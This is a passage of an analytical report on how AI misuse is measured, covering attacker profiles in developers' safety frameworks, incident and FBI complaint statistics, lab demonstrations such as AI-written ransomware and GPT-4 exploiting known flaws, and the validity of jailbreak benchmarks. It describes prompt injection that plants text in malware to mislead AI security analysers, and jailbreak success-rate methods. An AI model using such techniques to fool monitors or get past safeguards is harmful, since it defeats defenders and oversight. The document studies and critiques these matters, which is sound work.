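### Attackers in company safety frameworks

Zhang read the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers as they stood on 21 April 2026 and collected their descriptions of attackers who might seek help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company Magic gave one of the most specific descriptions: a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. The description covers the attacker's knowledge, time and money, but not whether anyone is helping. The frameworks from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either area.

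Many of the others use relative terms. Microsoft's framework gives a STEM education as an example of medium skill, while OpenAI's counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. A chemistry graduate could therefore be medium-skilled in Microsoft's framework and a novice in OpenAI's. If both companies reported that their models gave little help to the least skilled attackers, they might mean different groups of people.

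Anthropic, for example, describes attackers vaguely even when a lot depends on the description. In the document that accompanied its model Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the company wrote that it could not confidently rule out that the model could help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Its safety framework of April 2026 refers to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Such a team need not belong to a state, and neither phrase specifies a budget, a number of people or a length of time.

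Zhang's scheme would only partly solve this problem. Its "moderate" financial tier runs from $50,000 to $1 million, which would be very little for a state weapons programme. Most such programmes would probably fall into the top tier, over $10 million, so the scale would not distinguish a small state's programme from a superpower's. Zhang calls that tier preliminary because there is little data on such expensive operations. The other attributes may help more, since two programmes with similar budgets can differ in whether they have experienced specialists or their own facilities.

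### One test result, two attackers

Suppose a developer tests a model on a simulated company network, and the model reaches the protected data in 5 of 100 attempts. A real attacker could be a novice working alone with a weekend and a consumer subscription, or a team of five that includes an experienced intruder and has $500,000 and six months.

The novice might manage five attempts. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That is probably too high, because the developer's engineers may have connected the model to tools that the novice could not set up. The novice may also not recognise a success or know what to do next. However, the novice had almost no chance without the model, so nearly all of the chance that remains is uplift.

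The team has the resources for 100 attempts, which would give it about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once on the simulated network. Repeated attempts are less likely to work on a real network, because failed ones may alert the defenders. But the team could make one attempt against each of 100 similar companies and expect about five successes. It could also improve the software around the model, so the measured 5% may be too low for this team.

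But the team's experienced member might have broken into some of those companies without the model, so the main questions for the team are how much time the model would save and how many more companies the team could attack with it. For the novice, the question is whether the model makes it possible to attack at all.

The two questions require different follow-up studies. The developer could study the novice by giving beginners a weekend with the model and comparing them with beginners who have only a search engine. To study the team, it would have to compare groups that include specialists, working with and without the model for much longer. Finding no effect among beginners would not show that the model is no help to the team.

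### Evaluations that name no attacker

If the developer published only "5 of 100", readers would have to guess which attacker it had in mind. One might think of the novice and dismiss the result, while another might think of the team and call for the developer to withhold the model. Their disagreement would seem to be about the model, but it would come from assuming different attackers.

Comparisons between companies also become less reliable. Marginal risk depends on what an attacker could already do, so, as Zhang points out, two companies that assume different attackers measure it from different baselines. Outsiders also cannot check a claim that a test was realistic. Five attempts may be realistic for someone with a weekend and a small budget but not for a team with six months, and several companies' frameworks promise realistic testing without specifying such details.

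Zhang suggests that developers write the profile before they run a test, much as medical researchers register their analysis plans in advance, and that independent auditors check whether the test matches it. This would make it harder for developers to see the results and then choose an attacker who makes the model look safe. One objection is that companies worry about different attackers and should not have to adopt the same ones. Zhang replies that each company can fill in the common form differently, and that the differences will be visible.

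Readers may still treat a result for one profile as an assessment of the whole model. Zhang's scheme allows 12,500 combinations of tiers, and a developer can test only a few of them. Developers also cannot use the scheme to find out how many people fit a given profile, or whether any of them have attempted an attack.

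## Counts of reported incidents and crimes

Researchers and police forces count reported cases to find out what people have actually done with generative AI, which profiles of possible attackers do not show. The totals depend heavily on what people notice and choose to report.

### Press reports from 2023 and early 2024

The 191 cases that Marchal and colleagues collected from the press are now mostly of historical interest. Most involve models that took only text as input. Nearly nine in ten of the 191 exploited a model's ordinary capabilities, usually with tools that need little technical skill, and the rest were attacks on AI systems. The most common goals were influencing opinion (27%), making a profit (21%) and fraud (18%).

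Marchal and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of reported cases, but the table behind them counts tactics and adds up to 249, not 191. If someone fakes a politician's voice and spreads the recording through invented accounts, that case counts once as impersonation and once as sockpuppeting, which adds two to the total for influencing opinion. Goals that people tend to pursue with several tactics at once therefore get extra weight.

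The table gives only a range for the number of cases with each goal. Influencing opinion has 66 entries, 20 of them for impersonation, its most common tactic. It therefore accounts for at most 66 of the 191 cases (35%), if each case involved one tactic, and at least 20 (about 10%), if the tactics overlapped as much as possible. The same reasoning gives 22 to 45 cases of fraud (12% to 24%). The true figures are probably not at the extremes, because the average case involved only 1.3 tactics. Even so, the ranges overlap, so the table cannot establish that influencing opinion was more common than fraud.

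Attacks on AI systems account for 30 of the 249 entries, but 28 of those were research demonstrations or tests. All 11 entries for prompt injection, the most frequent of these attacks, were research. The two real-world cases were the artists' tool for spoiling training data and a chatbot called FreedomGPT that gave users uncensored answers. Neither much resembles a criminal taking over a company's AI system, though Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks and similar attacks may have happened without publicity.

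The research entries also affect the other percentages. Removing all 37 raises the share for influencing opinion from 27% to 31% without adding any cases of propaganda.

### Incident databases

Several public databases collect cases. Marchal and colleagues mention the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI incidents monitor and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. All three cover AI incidents of many kinds across many applications, so anyone who wants a figure for misuse has to separate deliberate acts from accidents and malfunctions.

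The MIT tracker once listed 426 incidents under malicious actors, more than twice the 191 press cases. The two counts cover different periods, use different definitions and include different kinds of AI, so the higher number does not necessarily mean that misuse doubled.

A rise in entries within one database is also hard to interpret. Misuse may have grown, but journalists may also have become more interested in it, or the maintainers may have had more time to add entries. Entries could also fall while the number of victims rises, because newspapers may stop reporting thefts that use cloned voices once such thefts are no longer news. These databases are more useful for finding examples of a new kind of misuse than for measuring how common it is.

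### Complaints to the FBI

Police data do not depend on which incidents editors choose to cover. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of $893 million. These made up 2.2% of the just over one million complaints the center received that year and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses.

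The FBI counts a complaint as "AI related" if it mentions artificial intelligence, whether or not the criminals used it. A complaint from a victim who thinks a caller used a cloned voice is counted even if the victim is wrong. So is a complaint about a fake investment scheme that falsely claimed to trade with AI. Someone who spent months writing to a chatbot, believing it was a person, would have no reason to mention AI, so that complaint would not be counted.

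People who repeat the figure often leave out its definition. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* gives the definition in its opening sentence but not in its headline. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026), a study of a darknet forum, describes the same figure as complaints "involving AI-enabled fraud". That wording implies that AI enabled the crimes, when the complaints only had to mention AI. It also implies that all the complaints were about fraud, but they include 763 about harassment or stalking and 95 about threats of violence.

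Investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71% of the total losses, from only 4,356 complaints. (The true share may be higher, because the breakdown by type of crime adds up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million.) This concentration helps to explain why the average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the average of $20,700 for all complaints.

The average loss in AI-related complaints was about twice the average for all complaints, but the mix of crimes accounts for about two-thirds of that gap. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints and only 7% of complaints overall. Among investment complaints, the average loss was about $145,000 when the complaint mentioned AI and $118,500 overall. Among the remaining complaints, the averages were about $14,500 and $13,100. The rest of the gap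 could be an effect of AI, but people who lost a great deal may also describe what happened in more detail, and so be more likely to mention AI.

Losses to investment fraud of every kind exceeded $8 billion. The FBI says the gap between that sum and the $632 million demonstrates that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true of many victims, but the gap does not demonstrate it, because it would be just as large if most of these frauds involved no AI. The FBI's report also describes criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that force trafficking victims to run cryptocurrency investment scams. Some of those workers may use chatbots, but a complaint from the person they defrauded is unlikely to establish that.

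A few large cases can change some of the other totals. In 135 complaints, businesses reported $30 million in losses to AI-related email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to obtain a payment. One more fraud as large as the $25 million video call would have nearly doubled that total.

Financial loss can also be the wrong measure of harm. Some applicants for remote jobs appear to disguise their voices in online interviews, possibly with AI. The FBI believes they generally want to get into the employer's computer network, so the $13 million in reported losses from AI-related employment scams may not reflect most of the damage.

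People aged 60 and over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-related ones, although they accounted for 39% of the AI-related losses. Their lower share of AI-related complaints may mean that they encounter AI in fraud less often, or that they are less likely to recognise it. The complaint data fit both explanations, which have different implications for the design of public warnings.

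The FBI did not record the AI label in its figures for 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to report yet. If the number rises in 2026, part of the rise may come from victims who suspect AI fraud because they have read about it.

### Sexual images

Sexual images made with AI are especially hard to count. Marchal and colleagues recorded 22 entries for images of adults and nine for images of children, together about 12% of their table. They classified half of the entries for adults under profit. All the victims in the harassment cases involving such images were female, and some were still at school.

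The FBI received 7,239 complaints about crimes against children, of which 214 (about 3%) referred to AI. It also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images unless the victim sends money or more images. It passed on more than 5,700 of these, all involving minors, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a US charity. These figures cover all sextortion, whether or not it involved AI, so they cannot be used to estimate AI misuse. Of the AI-related complaints, 1,764 concerned extortion, but that total includes threats unrelated to sexual images.

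The true numbers are almost certainly higher. The FBI notes that shame, fear and confusion often prevent victims of sextortion from asking for help. With AI, a person can also become a victim without sending anyone a picture or even knowing that the image exists, in which case they can't report it.

These crimes also count for almost nothing in any ranking by financial loss. The AI-related complaints about crimes against children involved reported losses totaling $9,866, less than a fourteenth of the average loss per AI-related investment complaint.

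The number of reported incidents depends heavily on the unit of counting. In early 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had it turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures, many of which appeared publicly on the social network X. An incident database might reasonably count the whole episode as one incident, while a police force would count complaints and a charity that searches for abusive material would count images. These counts could differ by several orders of magnitude even if all of them were accurate.

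Grok's images were also unusually visible because they appeared on a public platform, where journalists and researchers could see them. Similar images made with downloaded software and never shared leave no public trace. An increase in counted images after such an episode may therefore partly reflect a move from private software to a public platform.

### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

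Ransomware is malicious software that blocks access to a victim's computers until the victim pays. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Two of the four researchers worked on cybersecurity at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a security company.

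The working paper is dated April 2025, and by September the trade press was repeating its main figure as fact. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, 2025) said that the statistic "isn't theoretical" and that AI had powered more than 2,272 attacks. MIT took the working paper offline at the end of October, after security specialists had ridiculed it.

The figure depends on a very broad definition of AI use. Siegel and colleagues started with 2,811 recorded attacks and attributed 2,272 of them, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled" groups. That is exactly the total number of attacks they list for eight such groups, so every attack by a group labelled as an AI user counted, with no separate evidence about the attack itself. If one LockBit member had once used a chatbot to edit a ransom note, all 815 of the group's attacks would have been included. The paper's summary then describes the attacks by these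 groups as driven by AI.

The denominator is just as doubtful. Siegel and colleagues call 2,811 the total number of recorded ransomware events, but a later table in the paper lists ten groups whose attacks in 2024 add up to exactly 2,811. The total therefore seems to leave out every other ransomware group and all of 2023. Play and Medusa account for the difference between 2,272 and 2,811, but the table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", so the share could have been 100% by the paper's own labels.

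The evidence for labelling the groups is thin. For four of the eight, including the two largest, the footnotes cite advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) pointed out that none of those advisories mentions AI. These four groups account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks, or three-quarters.

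For a fifth group, Akira, the footnote cites a web page whose title describes the gang as "poised" to use AI in 2025, a prediction about a later year. Only the source for FunkSec has a title that describes AI use already under way, and that title includes the word "alleged". Counting only FunkSec's 74 attacks would have reduced the headline figure from 80% to under 3%.

Siegel and colleagues also treated clever behaviour as a sign of AI. Their examples include ransomware that picks out valuable files, deletes backups or sets the ransom according to what the victim can afford. Ordinary software can pick out files and delete backups, and a criminal with access to the victim's financial records can set the ransom. The paper also cites WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread in 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*,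 critics objected to the use of malware that had been inactive for years, and specialists could not tell how the researchers had established that AI was involved.

One of those critics, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous" and said it resembled marketing. Another, Marcus Hutchins, said he laughed even harder when he read the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. The suspicion of marketing is understandable, because Safe Security's co-founder was one of the authors and the paper urged organisations to adopt AI-powered defences. A newsletter from MIT CAMS, the university's cybersecurity programme, also promoted the paper beneath a photograph of him with the two MIT authors. But the arithmetic and the footnotes are better reasons to reject the figure than the commercial interest, since plenty of sound security research comes from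 companies.

The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, and only 16 of them, or 0.4%, referred to AI. This low share does not show that AI plays almost no part in ransomware, because the complaints leave out AI use that victims could not see. Victims see locked files and a demand for money, but they rarely learn who wrote the program, let alone whether the programmer had help from a chatbot. Neither the FBI figure nor the MIT figure, which included AI use that nobody had shown, is a usable estimate of how often ransomware gangs use AI.

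### Which way the errors run

A count of reported crimes is too low when victims don't report them. The FBI says that some organisations hit by ransomware report no loss at all, and that its figures normally exclude lost business and the cost of repairs. If victims of some crimes are less likely to report than others, the count also misstates how common each crime is relative to the others. For example, a company that has to explain a missing payment to its bank has a strong reason to file a complaint, while a teenager threatened with the publication of a sexual image has strong reasons not to. Duplicate complaints raise the count, but probably by much less than unreported crimes lower it.

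Selection by the media also lowers the total, because most cases never become news, but it distorts the apparent mix of cases more. Marchal and colleagues accept that fakes of real people may lead their list partly because the press pays more attention to them. Police complaints miss other kinds of misuse. A voter who believes an invented story about a candidate has lost no money and may have no crime to report, so attempts to influence opinion, the most common goal in the press data, hardly appear in the FBI's figures.

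Undetected AI use also makes counts too low, and more so for some kinds of misuse than others. A strange voice or a flickering face may reveal a fake, but a well-written email looks much the same whether a person or an AI wrote it. Counts therefore probably overstate the share of misuse that involves faked voices and faces, compared with text and computer code.

A complaint system can understate AI use in fraud when it is common and overstate it when it is rare, because some victims don't notice AI and others wrongly suspect it. Suppose that 1,000 people report a fraud, and that criminals used AI against 400 of them. If a quarter of those 400 notice and say so, and 5% of the other 600 wrongly report AI, the count is 100 plus 30, or 13% of complaints, when the true share is 40%. If criminals used AI against only 20 of the 1,000, the same rates give five correct reports of AI and 49 mistaken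 ones, or 5.4% of complaints, when the true share is 2%.

Changes in the count over time are also unreliable, because the count can rise when criminals' use of AI does not. If AI use stays at 400 cases from one year to the next but half of those victims learn to recognise it, the count rises by 77%, from 130 to 230.

To get a better estimate, investigators would have to examine the messages, recordings and seized equipment from a random sample of complaints, whether or not the victim had mentioned AI. This would be slow and expensive, and it would still miss AI use that left no trace. Marchal and colleagues suggest a system for sharing anonymised data, like the one the aviation industry uses for safety information. This could bring in cases that companies now keep to themselves, but only if the company knew that AI was involved.

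## Laboratory demonstrations of attacks

Counts of reported cases provide little information about attacks that nobody has noticed or tried yet, but researchers can build such attacks themselves and record what happens. The results depend on how much help the researchers give the attacker, what they count as success and which parts of a real attack they leave out.

### PromptLock and Ransomware 3.0

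On 26 August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. ESET researcher Anton Cherepanov had found the program on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files with many antivirus products. PromptLock contained prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download, and the model wrote the harmful code while the program ran.

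ESET (2025) said it had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and that the program was probably a proof of concept or unfinished work. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the program's Bitcoin address traced back to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, so a criminal could hardly have expected to collect the ransom.

PromptLock came from New York University's Tandon School of Engineering. Md Raz, a doctoral student and lead author of the team's paper, said the team uploaded the program to VirusTotal during final testing, according to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*. The team had not clearly marked it as academic work. The program does not function outside a laboratory, according to NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*. On 3 September ESET added the university's explanation to its announcement but still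 called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment behind the program. The researchers simulated a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, and prepared ten sets of files for each, with ten sensitive files in every set. Two of OpenAI's downloadable models, one larger than the other, then attacked all 30 sets. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of runs.

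| Task | Larger model: successes in 30 runs | Smaller model: successes in 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey the computer | 30 | 28 |
| List its files | 30 | 30 |
| Pick out sensitive files | 29 | 21 |
| Read those files | 7 | 28 |
| Choose a type of attack | 30 | 30 |
| Carry out the attack | 26 | 22 |
| Write a ransom note | 30 | 30 |

The larger model did poorly on the file-reading task because it often refused to extract private data. The attack continued despite these refusals because the program moved on to the next task. Raz and colleagues report success separately for each task, and their figures imply that at most 26 of the 60 runs completed every task. However, a run that failed one task could still lock the victim's files.

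Some of these successes meant less than they appear to. Raz and colleagues say that a model succeeded at picking out sensitive files only if it found all ten, and they report that the larger model succeeded in every run on the industrial controller. But they also report its accuracy there as 48%, or about five files in ten, so they must have used a looser test when counting successes. On the company server, the smaller model's encryption ran in eight of ten attempts but followed the intended standard in only one of those eight. Every ransom note counted as a success, although in the one run that the paper describes in detail, the note was not personalised because the model had refused to read the files.

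The researchers also gave the attacker a great deal. They assumed that the victim had already run the program and that the computer could reach an AI model. They left out how an intruder gets in, avoids security software, spreads to other machines and collects the money. Nearly everything they tested therefore belongs to the last of the seven stages in Hutchins and colleagues' kill chain. (The paper calls its first phase "reconnaissance", but this means surveying a computer that is already infected, not choosing a victim.)

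The researchers fixed the order of the tasks and offered three types of attack, so the models did not plan the whole attack, although the paper's summary might suggest that they did. In 59 of the 60 runs, the model chose only the type the researchers considered right for that kind of machine. In the remaining run, it chose that type and a second one.

The experiment shows that by August 2025 freely available models could write working code for this part of an attack without a person correcting them. It does not show uplift, because ordinary ransomware already locks files without AI, and Raz and colleagues did not run any on the same machines for comparison.

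They argue that AI would make ransomware cheaper and harder to detect. Their estimate of $0.70 per attack covers only the cost of using the model, not the cost of breaking in. Their evidence on detection includes a recorded run in which the program encrypted nine files without a burst of disk activity, but any program that handled only nine files would cause little disk activity.

They also point out that the model writes different code each time. Cherepanov replied in an interview published by ESET that the program requesting the code stays the same, so security software can flag it. Raz told CyberScoop that no major antivirus product had detected the file on VirusTotal. Both statements can be true, because a file that is new to antivirus companies may be easy to block once they have examined it.

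### How the prototype became news

The full headline of TechRadar's *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* added that "we should all be worried", though the article called PromptLock a proof of concept. Other reports misstated the findings. For example, iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* said the models had correctly flagged 63% to 96% of sensitive files, depending on the type of system. The paper's range is 38% to 83%. The 96% matches a different measurement, the share of the larger model's chosen files that it then attacked successfully.

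ESET correctly judged that the program was probably a proof of concept, but did not know who had written it. Raz told iTnews that the false alarm showed such systems to be "sophisticated enough to deceive security experts". This is a weak argument, because an unlabelled file can mislead people about its origin whether or not it works well.

PromptLock was still cited as evidence after the correction. In November 2025 TechCentral.ie's *AI-based malware makes attacks stealthier and more adaptive* (2025) included it among five "newly discovered malware families" reported by Google, although Dataconomy (2025), summarising the same Google report, described PromptLock as a proof of concept. In December ESET cited its discovery of PromptLock when it announced that AI-powered malware had moved "from theory to reality", but PromptLock was a university prototype and is poor support for that claim.

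Real attacks offered better support. SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* contrasted the prototype with a real extortion campaign that Anthropic had reported in the same month. By July 2026, *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) had reported a real attack run by a language model. These cases are evidence that criminals use AI in extortion, but they do not show that the New York prototype would have worked on a real victim's network.

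### An agent and 15 known software flaws

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 could exploit software flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet repaired. The researchers set up 15 of these flaws in isolated copies of real software. The agent exploited 13 of them (87%) when it was given the public description of each flaw, but only one (7%) without it. The description, a paragraph or so of text, was the most important help the agent received, whereas in the later New York experiment the researchers gave the attacker access to the computer.

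The 87% success rate is the share of flaws exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts succeeded 40% of the time, so an attacker who can try only once should expect the lower rate.

Fang and colleagues took some care to rule out memorised answers. Eleven of the flaws became public after the model's training data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them. But the agent could also search the web, so its success rate may include attacks it found online rather than worked out itself. The sample was also not random, because the researchers could use only flaws they managed to reproduce, which excluded closed-source software.

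Fang and colleagues compared their agent with nine other language models and two widely used scanners, all of which scored zero. This comparison is less informative than it sounds. They acknowledge that the scanners cannot carry out an attack on their own, and they could not run the scanners on several of the flaws. A comparison with a person who had the same descriptions would have been more useful. They estimated that an expert would need half an hour and cost $25 per flaw, against $8.80 for the agent, but did not measure any expert's performance.

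Fang and colleagues concluded that the agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the descriptions, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases and exploited only one of those five. This suggests that the descriptions helped with the attack itself as well as with the search.

Press and specialists drew very different lessons from the study. ITPro headlined its coverage *AI's use as a hacking tool has been overhyped*. The security specialist Chris Rohlf rejected the study's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reported the study's 87% and zeros but omitted the 7%, in a passage that calls the change in attackers' abilities "qualitative". A reader who saw only one of the two percentages could be alarmed or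 reassured, depending on which one it was.

Neither figure describes current models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, nearly all without human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In a separate test, the model analyzed 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser and built working attacks on eight of the flaws they fixed. Anthropic notes that a real campaign also requires finding targets, delivering the attack and avoiding detection.

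The results still depend partly on what testers supply. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 898 real flaws, but it gave the agents an input that triggers the flaw and, for the main experiments, switched off the models' safeguards. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that agents benefited from extra information about a task and that exploring without guidance was still a bottleneck, although some agents discovered real flaws the testers hadn't known about.

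### Text planted for an AI security assistant

The agents in those studies attacked ordinary software, whereas prompt injection targets an AI system. CyberScoop used the term for PromptLock, but PromptLock's makers wrote instructions for a model they had chosen and did not insert text into anyone else's application.

*ALIBI* (2026) is closer to the usual meaning. Some security analysts use language models to help decide whether a program is malicious, and the study tests what happens when the program contains text meant to make it look legitimate. As in the attack on the recruiter's CV-reading model, the model has to judge material that the attacker wrote.

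The researchers used controlled samples in an isolated environment and did not release any modified malware. A wrong verdict from an assistant in these conditions would show that planted text can mislead it. Whether the malware would then infect anyone depends on what else a company does with the file, since another product or a human reviewer may still catch it.

There is some evidence that attackers had already tried the idea. Dataconomy's summary of Google's November 2025 report describes a malicious program called FRUITSHELL, with built-in prompts designed to get past AI-based security analysis, and lists it separately from the experimental programs. The prompts are good evidence of what FRUITSHELL's author intended, but not that they ever worked against a security product. TechCentral.ie claimed in a headline that such malware "makes attacks stealthier", which would require a measurement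 of how often it escaped detection.

### Toxic compounds that nobody made

The most widely reported of these demonstrations was done entirely on a computer. For a Swiss conference on arms control in 2021, researchers at a drug-discovery company used their software to list molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the software produced 40,000 in less than six hours, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new compounds.

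*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, reported that the software predicted many of the molecules to be more toxic than VX. The researchers did not make or test any of them. The list included real nerve agents, which suggests that some of the predictions were sound, but this does not establish an error rate for the new compounds. Success was defined as high predicted toxicity, and the evidence that the molecules were dangerous came partly from the same software that proposed them.

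Headlines described the predicted molecules as weapons. HotHardware's was *Researchers Claim An AI Developed 40K Lethal Chemical Weapons*, although the article quoted the researchers' phrase "without being overly alarmist". VICE's *Researchers Tweak Pharmaceutical AI to Create 40,000 Biowarfare Agents* also confused chemical weapons with biological ones. A predicted molecule becomes a weapon only if someone can make, handle and deliver it, and the exercise tested none of those steps.

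The conference's organisers, Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), gave a calmer assessment in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*. They called the result a wake-up call but pointed out that established chemical agents would be easier for an attacker to use than new ones. By this argument, a new way to design poisons adds little risk from an attacker who has an easier route to an old one. They also noted that earlier fears that 3D printing would help people evade controls on weapons equipment had so far not come true. One of the four, Cédric Invernizzi, also co-wrote the original article, so the two papers did not come from opposing camps.

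The danger also depends on who has the list of 40,000 molecular structures. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* distinguishes laypeople, committed groups with some expertise and equipment, and states. A layperson could do almost nothing with the list, while a state may be able to rebuild the necessary data and models. Restricting data is therefore most likely to matter for the groups in between. The study's example of such a group is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin, an already known agent, in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

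### The debate over publishing

The main argument for publishing demonstrations is that defenders can prepare before attackers act. Raz and colleagues recommend watching access to sensitive files, planting decoy files and controlling which AI services a company's computers can contact. Raz also welcomed the publicity around PromptLock because it got people talking about defences. Brackmann and colleagues make a similar case for research in the life sciences, saying that the earlier people consider risks, the easier they are to reduce.

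This argument is strongest when researchers find a repairable fault. If an agent discovers an unknown flaw in a browser, its developers can fix it for every user, and the researchers can withhold the details until then. Anthropic published technical details only for some of the flaws that developers had already repaired. By contrast, Ransomware 3.0 showed that a downloadable model will write certain code, and nobody can recall the copies that people already have. The warning may still be worth giving, but its value depends on whether companies change their defences in response.

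Critics have reason to worry about publicity, because security companies and universities both gain attention from being first. In this case, ESET claimed the first discovery and the New York team claimed the first demonstration. Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" and said the coverage was widespread because the program had been presented as malware in the wild. The attention therefore depended partly on the mistaken belief that criminals were using the program, which the experiment could not show. This does not make the measurements wrong, but it gives everyone involved a reason to prefer the larger claim, so readers should check how the researchers defined success before they rely on a percentage.

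The other objection is that publication may teach criminals. According to MITRE, intruders have adopted published research, so the concern is reasonable in general, but these cases provide little evidence either way. The extortionist in Anthropic's August 2025 report was already at work when the New York paper appeared, and FRUITSHELL came before *ALIBI*. Publication can hardly have given those attackers the idea, though it could still help others who are less capable. Because the attacks came first, neither paper was an early warning of the general threat.

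Researchers try to limit how much their work helps attackers by withholding some material. Fang and colleagues left the agent's instructions out of the public version of their paper. The New York team told CyberScoop that it had withheld scripts and other material for fear that attackers would use them, but it had already uploaded the program to VirusTotal, where ESET's analysts recovered the instructions inside it. The *ALIBI* team was more cautious, publishing no attack code and sending no active malware to VirusTotal.

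Secrecy also makes a demonstration harder to check. Without the instructions, outsiders cannot exactly repeat the test in which GPT-4 reportedly exploited 13 of 15 flaws, and *ALIBI* acknowledges that its use of closed commercial models limits reproducibility. Fang and colleagues offered to share their instructions on request. This is a sensible compromise if they check who is asking, because sceptical specialists can then repeat the experiment without the instructions becoming public.

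## Benchmark and red-team scores

Laboratory demonstrations are hard to compare because each team builds its own attack and target. Benchmarks give many AI models the same tasks, so testers can score the models as percentages and rank them. Testers can also run thousands of attempts without recruiting volunteers.

The simplest benchmarks are lists of harmful requests. A tester sends each request to the model, and a judge decides whether the response gives harmful help. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for refusal phrases, or another language model. The attack success rate is usually the share of requests that got harmful help at least once. If each request is sent several times, this rate can be much higher than the share of responses that gave harmful help.

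Expert red-teaming is less standardised because specialists probe a system in whatever way they think will work. This is a good way to find weaknesses nobody had thought of, but it produces a success rate only if the specialists also record their failed attempts.

Testers measure an agent's skill at cyberattacks by letting it attack computers set up for the purpose. A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time by having the agent exploit a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the agent has to complete a chain of steps.

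### When success rates are comparable

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw from them. For a comparison to be valid, the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each must measure its quantity accurately. Comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under the old one would be misleading, and Chouldechova and colleagues found similar mismatches in well-known jailbreak studies.

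One mismatch is in the number of tries. Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for an established rival, but they drew 392 responses per request for theirs and only one for the rival. Even if each response had a 1% chance of success, 392 responses would include at least one success 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how much an attacker could gain by repeating a request. They took 160 requests from a study by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to one of the safest models in that study. The success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods that Chu and colleagues tested reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the jailbreak may have added very little beyond what repetition achieved.

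A model can also get a worse score without being any more dangerous, by answering test requests that don't clearly break the rules. Chu and colleagues meant all 160 of their requests to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two harmless.

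Finally, judges make mistakes, and their error rates may differ between models. If the true success rate is α, and a judge recognises a share T of real successes and wrongly counts a share F of failures as successes, the reported rate will on average be Tα + F(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the reported rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for example, T is 0.90 and F is 0.30 for the first model, and T is 0.76 and F is 0.16 for the second.

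The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small downloadable models, using the same 50 requests each time. For one attack, the success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for phrases of refusal, and 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 merely restated the request.

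The lower figure is more believable in that case, but the judge that looks stricter does not always record fewer successes. For another attack, the language model recorded a 37% success rate, while a third judge, trained on human preferences, recorded zero. Nobody had checked the language model's judgments against independent human labels, so its error rate is unknown.

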